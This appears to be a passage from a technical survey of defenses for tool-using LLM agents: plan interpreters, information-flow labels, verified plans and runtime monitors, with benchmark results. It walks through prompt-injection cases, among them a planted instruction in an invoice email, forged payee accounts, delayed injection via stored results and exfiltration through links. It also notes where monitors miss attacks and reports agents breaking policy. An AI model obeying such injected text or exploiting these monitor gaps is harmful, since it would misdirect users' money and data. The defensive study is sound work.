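The tested version of FIDES would have shown the planner Acme's account number at step 2, because it hid only untrusted values. SPA needs neither step 5 nor step 6, because its interpreter compares the amount with 500 itself. No model can get the comparison wrong, and the result doesn't have to go back to a planner.

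### Storing values between requests

The names in a SPA plan last for one request. While the plan runs, the interpreter keeps each result in a table under the name the plan gave it. The published pseudocode does not remove a value when the branch that created it ends. The scope rules still hold, because SPA has already rejected any plan that uses such a name outside its branch.

Users also refer back to earlier conversations, which requires storage that outlasts the plan. Girrens and Wang give an example much like the Acme request. On Monday, a user asks an agent to find an Acme invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the planner doesn't read it, a plan that pays the account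 listed in the invoice still sends the money to the attacker.

After a successful request, SPA gives a permanent reference to each value that a tool or the quarantined model produced, and it splits the record among three stores. One holds the value, another the label, and the third a description for later planners. Here is what the stores might contain after Monday's request, using the first two steps of the earlier Acme plan:

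| Reference | Description shown to later planners | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | "Find Acme's invoices"; "Matching emails with their dates"; a list of emails; from Monday's request | The emails, including the planted instruction | untrusted, private |
| `a2` | "Read the latest invoice"; "Amount and account on the invoice"; a number and a text; from Monday's request | 420 and the account ending 9931 | untrusted, private |

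Tuesday's planner receives the user's earlier requests and the second column, but not the last two. Whoever sent the email had no way to influence the quoted notes, because they come from Monday's plan. To use the invoice, the new plan must contain an explicit step:

```json
{"type": "retrieve", "artifact_id": "a2", "output": "invoice"}
```

The step loads the whole value, and later steps can pick out its fields. The step also restores Monday's label and adds any restrictions from the decisions that led to it. If Tuesday's plan tries to pay the account on the invoice, SPA treats that account as if it had just arrived in an email.

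Requiring this step also keeps untrusted data from gaining a trusted label. SPA gives each literal in a plan the same trusted label as the user's request. If the planner could read the stored invoice, it might copy the attacker's account number into the plan as a literal, and the number would then be labelled as trusted. FIDES prevents this by lowering the trust of the whole context when the planner reads a value. Every literal the planner writes afterwards inherits that lower trust.

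A stored value can also go out of date. SPA's instructions tell the planner to retrieve an earlier result rather than call the same tool again, unless the request calls for a new action or a suitable result is missing. If the user corrects Acme's saved account on Tuesday morning, a plan that retrieves Monday's payee record will use the old account, and the record's trusted label won't prevent this. *PerMIT*'s stored blocks never change, but a block can have a lease, which could limit the problem. The interpreter uses the block's creation record and the current position in the sequence to check whether the lease has expired. PerMIT also has a model choose which memories to load. That model has no tools, reads no untrusted text and may return only block identifiers. The interpreter discards anything that doesn't match a stored block.

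### AgentDojo-MQ

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't measure whether an agent reuses stored results or whether an attack survives from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang converted all 97 of its user tasks into conversations of two to five turns to create AgentDojo-MQ. In one of the original workspace tasks, the user asks who is invited to a networking event. In the new version, the user first asks the agent to find the event, then asks for the invitees' email addresses in a later turn.

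The researchers drew a graph for each task by hand, showing which intermediate results each later action needed. A fixed program then cut the graph into turns, mostly at points where an earlier result or condition feeds a later tool call or answer. GPT-5.4 wrote a natural request for each turn from these specifications, and the researchers edited out ambiguous references and anything that revealed an answer the agent was supposed to find. The tools, injections and scoring functions are the same as in AgentDojo. The injected text is present from the start of the conversation, and scoring happens once, after the last turn.

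The graphs also show which turns should reuse an earlier result. Girrens and Wang counted a success when the later plan retrieved something that the right earlier turn had stored. In cases where a stored value existed, SPA's plans with GPT-5.4-nano as the planner succeeded 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. So the short descriptions are usually enough for a planner to find what it needs, although this measure doesn't show whether the plan then used the value correctly.

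The results cover only cases where a value existed, so they look better than what a user would experience. Without label checks, 16.8% of the opportunities for reuse had nothing to retrieve because the earlier turn hadn't stored a result. Counting such cases as failures lowers the success rate to 80.1% without label checks and 73.4% with them. In abstract mode, where most plans never run, the rate calculated this way is below 15%.

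| SPA configuration, planning with the installed tools | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Reuse where a value existed | Reuse counting missing values as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks, stored values visible to the planner | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | 76.1% |
| No label checks, descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 80.1% |
| Label checks, descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% | 73.4% |

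The top row is a control that measures how much usefulness SPA loses by hiding stored values. Showing them to later planners raised the completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points, and the effect wasn't consistent. Banking rose from 56.2% to 81.3% (four more tasks out of 16), while Travel fell from 70% to 50% (four fewer out of 20). In two of the Travel failures, the planner didn't produce a valid plan. Reuse appears slightly lower in the control because a planner that can see a value may copy it instead of retrieving it. On these figures, hiding stored values reduces usefulness far less than the label checks do, because the checks stopped about 45% of the runs before any of the plan's steps could take effect.

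The security figures are harder to interpret because few attacks succeeded. Attack success doubled when the planner could see stored values, but only from roughly three to six successes in 949 runs. With label checks on, there were about two. Girrens and Wang report that AgentDojo scored two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

Girrens and Wang warn that their attack is a weak test of delayed injection. Its injections were written for an agent that might obey them as soon as it reads a tool result. Most never became part of a later plan, even when the planner could read the stored text. An attacker who knew about the store could, for example, plant an instruction addressed to whoever next handles the invoice, or a plausible account number for Tuesday's payment. AgentDojo-MQ contains no attacks designed to exploit the store. Its results show that SPA can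 hide stored values and still reuse them, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous it would be to leave those values in view.

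## Deciding which step may run next

Stored values can affect a run only through the steps that use them. In SPA, a short routine called ExecutePlan works through those steps. It starts with a plan that has already passed SPA's checks and a table of named values. In simplified form, the routine that Girrens and Wang published looks like this:

```
run(steps, values, output):
  for each step, in the order written:
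    retrieve:   values[name] = the stored result that the step refers to
    q-llm:      values[name] = the quarantined model's reply to the step's prompt
    tool:       values[name] = the result of the step's tool on the step's inputs
    display:    add the step's text and values to output
    condition:  if the test holds, run(true_branch); otherwise run(false_branch)
    loop:       for each item in the collection, run(body)
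  return values, output
```

The routine stores tool results in `values` and never changes `steps`, so nothing that arrives during a run can add, remove or reorder steps. Tool names also come from the plan, because SPA's grammar lets stored values supply a tool's arguments but not its name. A plan therefore can't take a tool's name from an email and call that tool.

Stored values determine which branch of a condition runs and how many times a loop repeats, but the planner wrote all of those steps before any data arrived. The Acme plan has one condition and no loops, so only two sequences of tool calls are possible. The interpreter searches the mail and looks up the payee, then either pays and messages Dana or calls no more tools. A failed tool or check can cut either sequence short, but the planner never receives the error, so it can't revise the plan.

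A plan that includes a branch for every available tool loses most of this protection, as in the banking task described earlier.

The interpreter also has no control over what a tool does once it starts. SPA can run a tool inside a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit. Such a container would suit a currency converter with built-in rates better than a payment tool, which has to contact a bank.

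### The invoice request as states and transitions

The table below shows the constructed Acme plan as states and transitions, with one transition per row. It omits the text shown to the user.

| Current state | Guard | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEARCH | none | Search the mail and store the result as `mail` | READ |
| READ | none | Have the quarantined model extract `invoice` from `mail` | FIND_PAYEE |
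| FIND_PAYEE | none | Look up Acme in the saved payees and store the result as `payee` | CHECK_AMOUNT |
| CHECK_AMOUNT | `invoice.amount` is under 500 | none | PAY |
| CHECK_AMOUNT | `invoice.amount` is 500 or more | none | NOT_PAID |
| PAY | none | Pay `invoice.amount` to `payee.account` | TELL |
| TELL | none | Send Dana the fixed message | DONE |

Suppose the email in `mail` contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. No row forwards mail, so no state has a transition that would carry out the instruction. Whoever wrote the email can influence the amount, and therefore which of the two CHECK_AMOUNT rows applies, but both rows were in the plan before the email was opened.

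In SPA, no component even requests the forwarding, because the planner has already finished and the only model that reads the email has no tools. The outcome is less certain when a model chooses each call during the run and treats the plan as advice. Soteria works this way by default, although it checks its plans much more thoroughly before they run.

### Three checks before the first call

He and colleagues call their state machines guarded transition systems. Their main example is the plan to cancel a flight reservation described earlier:

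```
LOOKUP       look up the reservation             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    work out hours since booking        -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES  if hours <= 24                      -> DO_CANCEL
             otherwise                           -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL    cancel the reservation              -> DONE
```

The plan tests the 24-hour limit but omits the flown-status check that the airline's policy also requires.

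Soteria uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to try to prove three properties of each plan. The proofs rely on a contract for every tool. Each contract has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number.

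For each state *s*, Soteria builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes the values the plan's variables could have there. For each transition into the state, the formula includes the transition's guard, any updates to variables and the postcondition of any tool it calls. If several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their conditions with "or". It can then check the whole plan without calling a tool.

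**Every call meets its precondition.** For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v*, under guard *g*, the verifier must prove:

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*)

Here *P*ₐ is the tool's precondition. Suppose the payment tool in the Acme example requires an amount above zero. When the plan reaches PAY, Soteria can assume only that the amount is under 500. A credit note for −£20 would pass that test, so the proof fails. The planner could repair the plan by adding a test that the amount is positive.

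**The plan can't get stuck.** Every state before the end must be reachable, which means that some combination of values satisfies Σ(*s*). At a state with guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, at least one guard must also hold for every possible combination:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

If the Acme planner wrote one guard for amounts under 500 and another for amounts over 500, neither would match an invoice for exactly £500, so the plan would have no next step. Soteria would reject that plan. The cancellation plan passes this check because its two guards cover every number of hours.

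**Every path obeys the policy.** Let Φ be the set of policy rules. For every rule φ in Φ and every complete sequence of calls σ that the plan allows, the verifier must prove:

σ ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sequence satisfies the rule. He and colleagues write the flown-status rule roughly as follows:

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

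Every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and found that the passenger had flown none of it. The symbol ≺ means "comes before".

To test this rule, the verifier keeps a log that exists only in the proof. Whenever the plan calls a tool named in the rules, the verifier logs the call's position, arguments and result. At every final state, it compares the log with the rule. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the proof fails. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation. A plan that ran the check but ignored the result would also fail, since the rule requires the result to be true and the tool could return false.

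Soteria reports which rule failed and lets the planner try again, up to eight times in the main experiments. SPA never does this, because Girrens and Wang don't want a planner to keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. The risk in Soteria depends on how complete the rules are. Every attempt must satisfy the same rules, but repeated attempts give the planner more chances to find a plan that breaks the policy in a way the rules don't cover.

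The proofs also assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a tool's output violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the run because the proof no longer applies. When a plan asks a model for a judgement, the verifier assumes that the answer will meet the plan's requirement. Soteria checks the answer during the run and stops if repeated attempts don't produce an acceptable one.

### A plan as advice or as a limit

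In Soteria's default mode, a second model, the executor, makes the tool calls. It receives the plan as a flowchart, which Soteria simplifies as results arrive. For example, if a customer booked 26 hours ago, Soteria removes the branch for bookings made in the last 24 hours. The executor can still call any tool.

A program called SpecMonitor checks each of these calls. It first tests the tool's precondition, then adds the proposed call to a record of the run so far and checks whether the longer record would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call and sends the executor the reason, and the executor looks for another way to continue. The monitor is necessary even when the proof succeeds, because the executor might not follow the plan. In default mode, Soteria may also run a plan that it could only partly verify.

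Strict mode permits only the transitions whose guards and preconditions hold in the current state. It runs only fully verified plans and has no SpecMonitor. In He and colleagues' example, the executor tries to cancel a reservation when the plan's next step is the flown-status check. Soteria blocks the call and lists the available actions, and the executor then makes the check. After the plan finishes, Soteria silently drops any further tool calls. A model still proposes each call in strict mode, whereas SPA's interpreter makes the calls itself.

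Strict mode can block harmless requests. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the planner leaves out the lookup. Default mode still lets the executor do it, since no rule forbids it. Strict mode refuses because the current state allows only a cancellation.

That same freedom is a serious weakness against prompt injection. If Soteria ran the Acme plan in strict mode, a request to forward the mailbox would fail in every state. In default mode, the executor reads the tool results, so an instruction in an email could cause it to request the forwarding. SpecMonitor would block the call only if someone had written a rule against it. He et al. wrote four email rules for one of their benchmarks. Three require a subject, a body and an @ sign in the recipient's address, and the fourth requires the agent to read an email before deleting it. An email that sends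 the user's private data to an attacker could satisfy all four.

### Rules about what must still happen

During a run, a monitor can base its decisions only on what has happened so far and the action the agent proposes next. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies what such a monitor can enforce. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites Schneider's work to explain a limit of its own monitor, which can enforce only prefix-closed safety properties.

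A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation. A rule is "prefix-closed" if, whenever a complete run obeys it, every shorter run made from its opening steps does too. The flown-status rule fits both definitions. An agent breaks the rule when it cancels a reservation without the check, so a monitor can prevent the violation by blocking the cancellation.

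A liveness property means that something must eventually happen. One of He and colleagues' rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it:

∀*c*: write. ∃*c′*: read. *c* ≺ *c′* ∧ *c′*.path = *c*.path

This rule is always unsatisfied immediately after a write, because the agent hasn't read the file yet. A monitor that blocked every call that left the rule unsatisfied would never let the agent write anything, but if the monitor allows the write, the agent might stop without reading the file. Reversing the order to *c′* ≺ *c* would require the agent to read a file before writing to it, which a monitor could easily enforce.

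The verifier can handle the original rule because it examines the whole plan. If any path to success writes a file and then ends without reading it, the proof fails before the agent has written anything. In one of He and colleagues' runs without guardrails, Gemini 3 Flash listed some experiment results, wrote a summary file and finished. A verifier would have rejected a plan with only those two calls.

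SpecMonitor also checks for unfinished obligations when a task ends. This catches cases where the executor departed from a sound plan, but the check can only detect that the read is missing. If the agent has already used all 100 steps that He and colleagues allowed per task, it can't go back and do the read.

In the Acme request, "tell Dana" is an obligation of the same kind. In the transition table, PAY leads only to TELL, and TELL leads only to DONE, so every successful path that includes a payment also includes the message. Checking the plan can confirm that the message step is there, but not that it will succeed. If the messaging service is down, the plan can't reach DONE, even though the money has already gone.

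### What each monitor can look back on

Even among rules about the past, a monitor can enforce only those it has kept enough information to check. Systems differ greatly in what they keep.

In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a set of tests and a response. When an agent proposes an action, the tests receive that action and the current state. How much of the agent's history the tests can use seems to depend on what the deployer includes in the state. Sistla and colleagues classify AgentSpec as stateless, meaning that it judges each action in isolation, but this may be too simple. When *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec for comparison, the tests also received the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. The three rules in that experiment had little need for the earlier steps because they checked for file deletion, certain web uploads and access to system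 files.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a system that keeps the inputs and outputs of every call and can also query the tools for their current data. One of its rules for an online shop lets an agent open an order only after an earlier call has identified the customer and the shop's database confirms that the order belongs to them. The rule checks the database because the record of calls might not show who owns an order the agent hasn't opened yet.

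Refund checks also depend on current data. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. The policy permitted refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one in the order record and blocked the refund.

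Agent-C makes these comparisons while the model is writing the tool call. It translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether adding the call to the record would break any of them. Across open-weight models, conformance averaged 38% without guardrails, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, keeps a summary of the past instead of a list of calls. It is for agents that run commands on a computer, where a command's text may not show what it will do. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and monitors which files it reads and writes and what it tries to send over the network. It then decides whether to make the changes permanent.

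Its security state has three parts: a label for everything the agent has read, the agent's current privilege level, and labels for files and other resources. The main transition rules are simple:

- Reading a file adds the file's restrictions to the agent's label.
- Writing a file adds the agent's restrictions to the file's label.
- Copying a file gives the copy the original's restrictions without changing the agent's label.
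- Uploading a file changes no labels, but the policy checks them before allowing it.

If the policy allows action *a* in state *S*, Tether moves to δ(*S*, *a*), the state that the action produces. Otherwise, it stays in *S*. Sistla and colleagues formally proved that a refused action therefore leaves the labels unchanged.

In one Tether example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers over it, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy has changed the report's label. Tether would still block the second upload if the agent passed the list through ten temporary files, since the label moves with each copy. Sistla and colleagues argue that monitors that log events can follow such a chain only for a fixed number of steps.

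A summary also loses information. Tether's state records how sensitive a file is but cannot record whether an agent has checked a particular reservation, so someone would have to extend it to enforce the airline's flown-status rule. The agent's label also never becomes less restrictive under the published transition rules. In Sistla and colleagues' tests, some agents searched the whole disk for a piece of text, which opened secret files along the way. Tether treated those files as read and blocked later actions. Such mistakes accounted for 17 of its 74 false alarms across 1,590 harmless runs.

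| Component | What it can consult when deciding whether a step may run |
|---|---|
| SPA's interpreter | Its place in the plan and the current values |
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the current state, which may include earlier steps |
| Agent-C | The inputs and outputs of all earlier calls, and the tools' current data |
| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent, and the agent's privilege level |
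| SpecMonitor | All earlier calls, with their arguments, results and the sources of their inputs |
| Soteria's verifier | Every path through the plan, including later steps, but no actual data |

### How Soteria performed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline's customer service, 114 from an online shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files and other tools. These tasks test whether an agent follows policy and gets the work done, not whether it resists prompt injection. All the results come from the default mode, in which the executor chooses the calls and SpecMonitor checks them.

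Researchers compared Soteria with an agent that had only written instructions and with three guardrail systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against formal rules. Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules, was 100% with all four models on all three benchmarks. No alternative scored above 93% on any benchmark.

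The table shows success rates, meaning the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. The best result among the four alternatives is in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
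| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Some of these gains come from completing more work, and others from fewer violations. Opus completed 53.5% of the shop tasks without guardrails, including those in which it broke a rule, and 90.4% under Soteria. Without guardrails, it often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. In one exchange request, it made 11 lookup calls before giving up. Opus completed the same task under Soteria, whose plan specified which change to make and when.

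On Toolathlon, though, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria still scores higher in the table because most of the unguarded completions broke a rule, such as the requirement to read a file back. A deployer who considers that rule essential would prefer Soteria's result, but one who cares mainly about whether the finished file is correct might not.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini is also less certain than it appears in the table. He et al. ran the airline tasks five times with that model, giving Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria's conformance was still 100%, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

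To find out what each part contributed, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With SpecMonitor as well | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

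Verification made little difference on its own. A proof covers the calls in the plan, but the executor was free to make others. SpecMonitor accounts for most of the improvement in conformance and, for Gemini, most of the improvement in success. Strict mode would be a better test of how much the proofs help, because the executor couldn't depart from the verified plan.

Plans were much more likely to pass verification with sub-plans, even before the retries that the earlier figures allowed for. On the first attempt, 48.5% passed with sub-plans and 23.3% without them. The remaining failures were also easier to fix because most were syntax or type errors, whereas without sub-plans the planner kept producing plans that broke policy rules and needed redesigning.

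Planning adds to the cost of a conversation because Soteria writes a new plan each time the user replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents under Soteria and 3.1 cents without guardrails. With Opus, it cost 80 cents under Soteria and 32 cents without guardrails. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria reduced Opus's average cost on them from 97 cents to 43. SpecMonitor itself adds very little delay because it compares calls with a list, without querying a model or a solver.

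He and colleagues measured conformance against the same rules that SpecMonitor enforces. A monitor that blocks every call that would break a rule will score perfectly on rules about the past, however badly those rules express the policy. The perfect conformance score is therefore good evidence that the monitor works as designed, but much weaker evidence that the agents followed the airline's or the shop's policy. Agent-C's 100% score has the same limitation.

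He and colleagues also revised the rules while auditing the results, correcting some they had encoded wrongly and adding missing ones. This probably made the rules more accurate, but it means they didn't settle the rules before seeing how the agents behaved. A new deployment would have no benchmark results to help its authors find such mistakes.

At least one gap remains in the published airline rules. The policy offers $100 per passenger in compensation for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formal rules require the agent to confirm that the flight was cancelled or delayed and to pay one of the two amounts, but they don't require the amount to match the event. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay, and SpecMonitor would count the payment as conforming.

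## Checking values before they reach a tool that acts

A plan can take all its steps in a permitted order and still pay the wrong account. To prevent this, the runtime has to check where values came from before they reach a tool that pays, sends or deletes something. It uses the integrity and confidentiality labels introduced earlier, a rule for combining them, and a policy for each tool. The check must also cover decisions, because an email can influence a payment without supplying any of its arguments.

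### How labels combine

The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join (the lowest label at or above both) and a meet (the highest label at or below both). Two labels don't have to be comparable. For example, a deployer might rank both "medical" and "financial" above "public" without ranking either above the other. Their join would be a label at least as sensitive as both.

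Girrens and Wang use one lattice for confidentiality and another for integrity, and each value in SPA has a label from both. When a step combines two values, the result gets this label:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here *c* is confidentiality, *i* is integrity, ⊔ is the join and ⊓ is the meet. Confidentiality rises to the level of the more sensitive value, and integrity falls to the level of the less trusted one. A summary of a private, trusted report and a public, untrusted web page is therefore private and untrusted. The summary may not go to a tool that accepts private data but requires trusted inputs, although the report could. It also may not go to a tool that accepts only public data, trusted or not, although the web page could.

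Two levels of confidentiality can't express that Dana may read one private document but not another. FIDES can instead label each value with the set of people who may read it. When it combines values, it keeps only the people who appear in every set. In an example from Costa and colleagues, three people may read each of two documents, and two people may read text that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

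Suppose the user and Acme may read an invoice, and the user and Dana may read a budget note. Only the user may then read a message based on both. Adding sources can shrink the set of readers but never enlarge it.

Integrity labels can be sets too. Each label lists everyone who might have written a value. When two values are combined, the result's label is the union of their labels, because anyone who could change either source could change the result.

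Someone still has to decide who belongs in each set. For their tests, Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. They acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely, so this rule can block a message to someone who already has the information.

### SPA's flow rule

In SPA, a value may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if both of these conditions hold:

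C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

C and I give the confidentiality and integrity levels, and ⊑ means "at or below". The destination must be cleared for data at least as confidential as the source, and the source must be at least as trusted as the destination requires.

Each tool has an input policy that sets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity its inputs may have. Each tool also has an output label, because the arguments of a call don't show where the result comes from. The mail search in the Acme plan receives only the words "Acme invoice", which the planner wrote, but it returns private text written by outsiders. SPA combines the output label with the labels of the inputs, so a currency converter that the deployer trusts still returns an untrusted amount if the plan gives it an untrusted amount.

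To account for decisions, SPA keeps a program-counter label, written *pc*. It combines the label of the user's request with the labels of all the values that determined whether the current step would run. For a step that uses values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the effective input label is:

λ_eff = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ(*x*) is the label of *x*. SPA compares this combined label with the tool's input policy.

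A routine called VerifyPlanIFC applies these rules to the whole plan before any tool runs. In simplified form, with "+" standing for the combination rule, it works like this:

```
check(steps, labels, pc):
  for each step, in the order written:
    retrieve:   labels[name] = the stored label + pc
    q-llm:      labels[name] = pc + the labels of the inputs
    tool:       effective = pc + the labels of the inputs
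                if effective breaks the tool's input policy, reject the plan
                labels[name] = effective + the tool's output label
    display:    replace any item that breaks the display policy
    condition:  check both branches, with pc + the labels of the tested values
    loop:       check the body, with pc + the label of the collection
```

The raised program-counter label applies only inside the branch or loop. The routine restores the earlier label at the next step after a condition. A single pass is enough because names in SPA never change value. If a loop could reassign variables, a checker might have to go through the loop body several times, since a label set at the end of one iteration could affect the start of the next.

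SPA rejects a plan if any step other than `display` breaks a policy. If a `display` step breaks one, SPA replaces the forbidden item with a redaction marker and shows the user the rest. Girrens and Wang allow this because displaying text has no effect outside the runtime.

Checking in advance also makes SPA's labels coarse. The checker has no real data to inspect, so it has to give every result from a tool the same label. If a banking tool returns transactions whose subject lines come from outsiders, SPA treats the amounts and dates as untrusted too. FIDES checks each call as the planner requests it and can label the fields separately. Girrens and Wang suggest field-level labels as future work.

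### Why SPA rejects the invoice plan

The table below applies VerifyPlanIFC to the constructed Acme plan. It uses the policy described earlier and assumes that the user's request is public and trusted. The messaging tool may receive only public data, whether trusted or untrusted.

| Step | Program-counter label | Combined label of the inputs | Effective label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mail | public, trusted | public, trusted | public, trusted | Passes; `mail` is private and untrusted |
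| Extract the invoice details | public, trusted | private, untrusted | private, untrusted | Passes; `invoice` is private and untrusted |
| Look up the saved payee | public, trusted | public, trusted | public, trusted | Passes; `payee` is private and trusted |
| Pay, if the amount is under £500 | private, untrusted | private, untrusted | private, untrusted | Fails: the tool requires trusted inputs |
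| Tell Dana, in the same branch | private, untrusted | public, trusted | private, untrusted | Fails: the tool may receive only public data |

SPA would reject the whole plan at the payment step, so the agent would never search the mail. The last row shows what would happen if the payment had passed.

Both the amount and the decision to pay depend on the invoice, and either dependency alone would make the payment fail. Even if the user typed the amount, the payment would fail because of the program-counter label if the plan still tested the invoice first. SPA would accept the payment only if the user supplied the amount and the plan didn't consult the invoice before paying, which leaves little for the agent to do.

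The message to Dana fails the check because its arrival alone reveals that the invoice is under £500. If the plan sent the same message from both branches, Dana couldn't tell from it which branch had run, but SPA doesn't compare the branches, so it would still block the message.

The planner can avoid this by putting the message after the condition, where the program-counter label is public and trusted again. The message must then be true in both cases, such as "I have checked Acme's latest invoice." FIDES would block even that message if the planner wrote it after inspecting private data, because its context label doesn't go back down.

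SPA's policies also apply to tools rather than individual recipients. If the user wanted Dana to be able to read private mail, the deployer would have to let the messaging tool send private data to anyone, or install a separate tool for messages to her. FIDES's sets of readers handle this case more easily.

### FIDES's two policies

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for FIDES. One covers consequential actions, such as payments, and allows a call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The other covers confidentiality. If *S* is the set of people who may read a piece of information and *R* is the set of people who can read a channel, FIDES may send the information through that channel only if:

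R ⊆ S

If only the user and Dana are allowed to read a note, the agent can send it to Dana directly but can't post it in a group chat that includes anyone else.

If the confidentiality policy is used alone, a prompt injection can still make the agent send a message, but the message can't contain information that its recipients aren't allowed to read. The policy on consequential actions, used alone, lets a planner send private data to anyone as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the call. Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases, because the user probably intended the release if no attacker could have affected it.

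They used looser versions in their AgentDojo tests, which covered 27 tools:

- **21 tools**, including those for payments, password changes and deleting files, required only the choice of tool to be trusted. FIDES ignored the labels of the arguments.
- **5 tools**, including email and direct messages, ran if the call satisfied the confidentiality policy or if the choice of tool was trusted.
- **1 tool**, which adds people to a calendar event, had to satisfy both requirements.

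The confidentiality check in these tests also blocked messages that contained untrusted links. Opening such a link could send private data to an attacker's server as part of the web address.

The tested payment rule would work badly for the Acme request. To decide whether to pay, FIDES's planner inspects a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted mail, which makes the planner's context untrusted. The rule would then refuse the payment, even to the saved account. If the user dropped the £500 limit, the planner wouldn't have to inspect anything, so its context would stay trusted. The rule would then let it pay the account printed on the invoice, because the rule doesn't check the payment's arguments.

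No attack succeeded in the banking tests when policies were on. But those results are weak evidence that the payment rule would stop a forged invoice, because the attack that Costa and colleagues used works by planting instructions, and a forged invoice can work without them. Their basic policy for consequential actions would stop a forged invoice, because it also requires trusted arguments.

### Separate rules for each argument

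SPA's combined check is equivalent to requiring every argument, and the decision to make the call, to satisfy the same policy. In a payment, however, the account determines who gets the money and the amount determines how much, while the payment reference may affect neither. A rule strict enough for the account may therefore be needlessly strict for the reference.

FIDES labels each argument separately, so a deployer could require a payment's account to be trusted but accept an untrusted amount. The table compares the possible rules on three versions of the Acme request.

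| Rule for the payment tool | Saved account, with the £500 test | Account from the invoice, with the £500 test | Account from the invoice, with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA: all arguments and the decision must be trusted | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| FIDES's basic policy: the choice of tool and all arguments must be trusted | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| FIDES's tested rule: only the choice of tool must be trusted | refuses | refuses | allows |
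| Only the account must be trusted | allows | refuses | allows no payment to this account |

Requiring only the account to be trusted gives the user the most useful result here. The agent can pay Acme, and an attacker can't redirect the money. But whoever wrote the invoice still controls the amount, up to the £500 limit, and can block the payment by asking for more. An outsider who forges an invoice gains nothing directly, because the money goes to Acme. Acme could profit by inflating its invoices, and a label on the account wouldn't prevent that.

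A trusted label also doesn't show that the account is the right one, since every account in the payee list has the same label. Some systems therefore record more about where each value came from.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a monitor that checks each argument against a contract for that argument's role. PACT records the sources that contributed to a value (*O*), its trust level (*τ*) and any obligations that remain unresolved (*B*). When values combine, it merges these records:

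⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩ + ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩ = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The trust level is much like SPA's integrity label, but PACT also records all of the sources. With that record, a contract could require that an account come from the payee list, whereas a trust label alone would accept an account from any trusted source.

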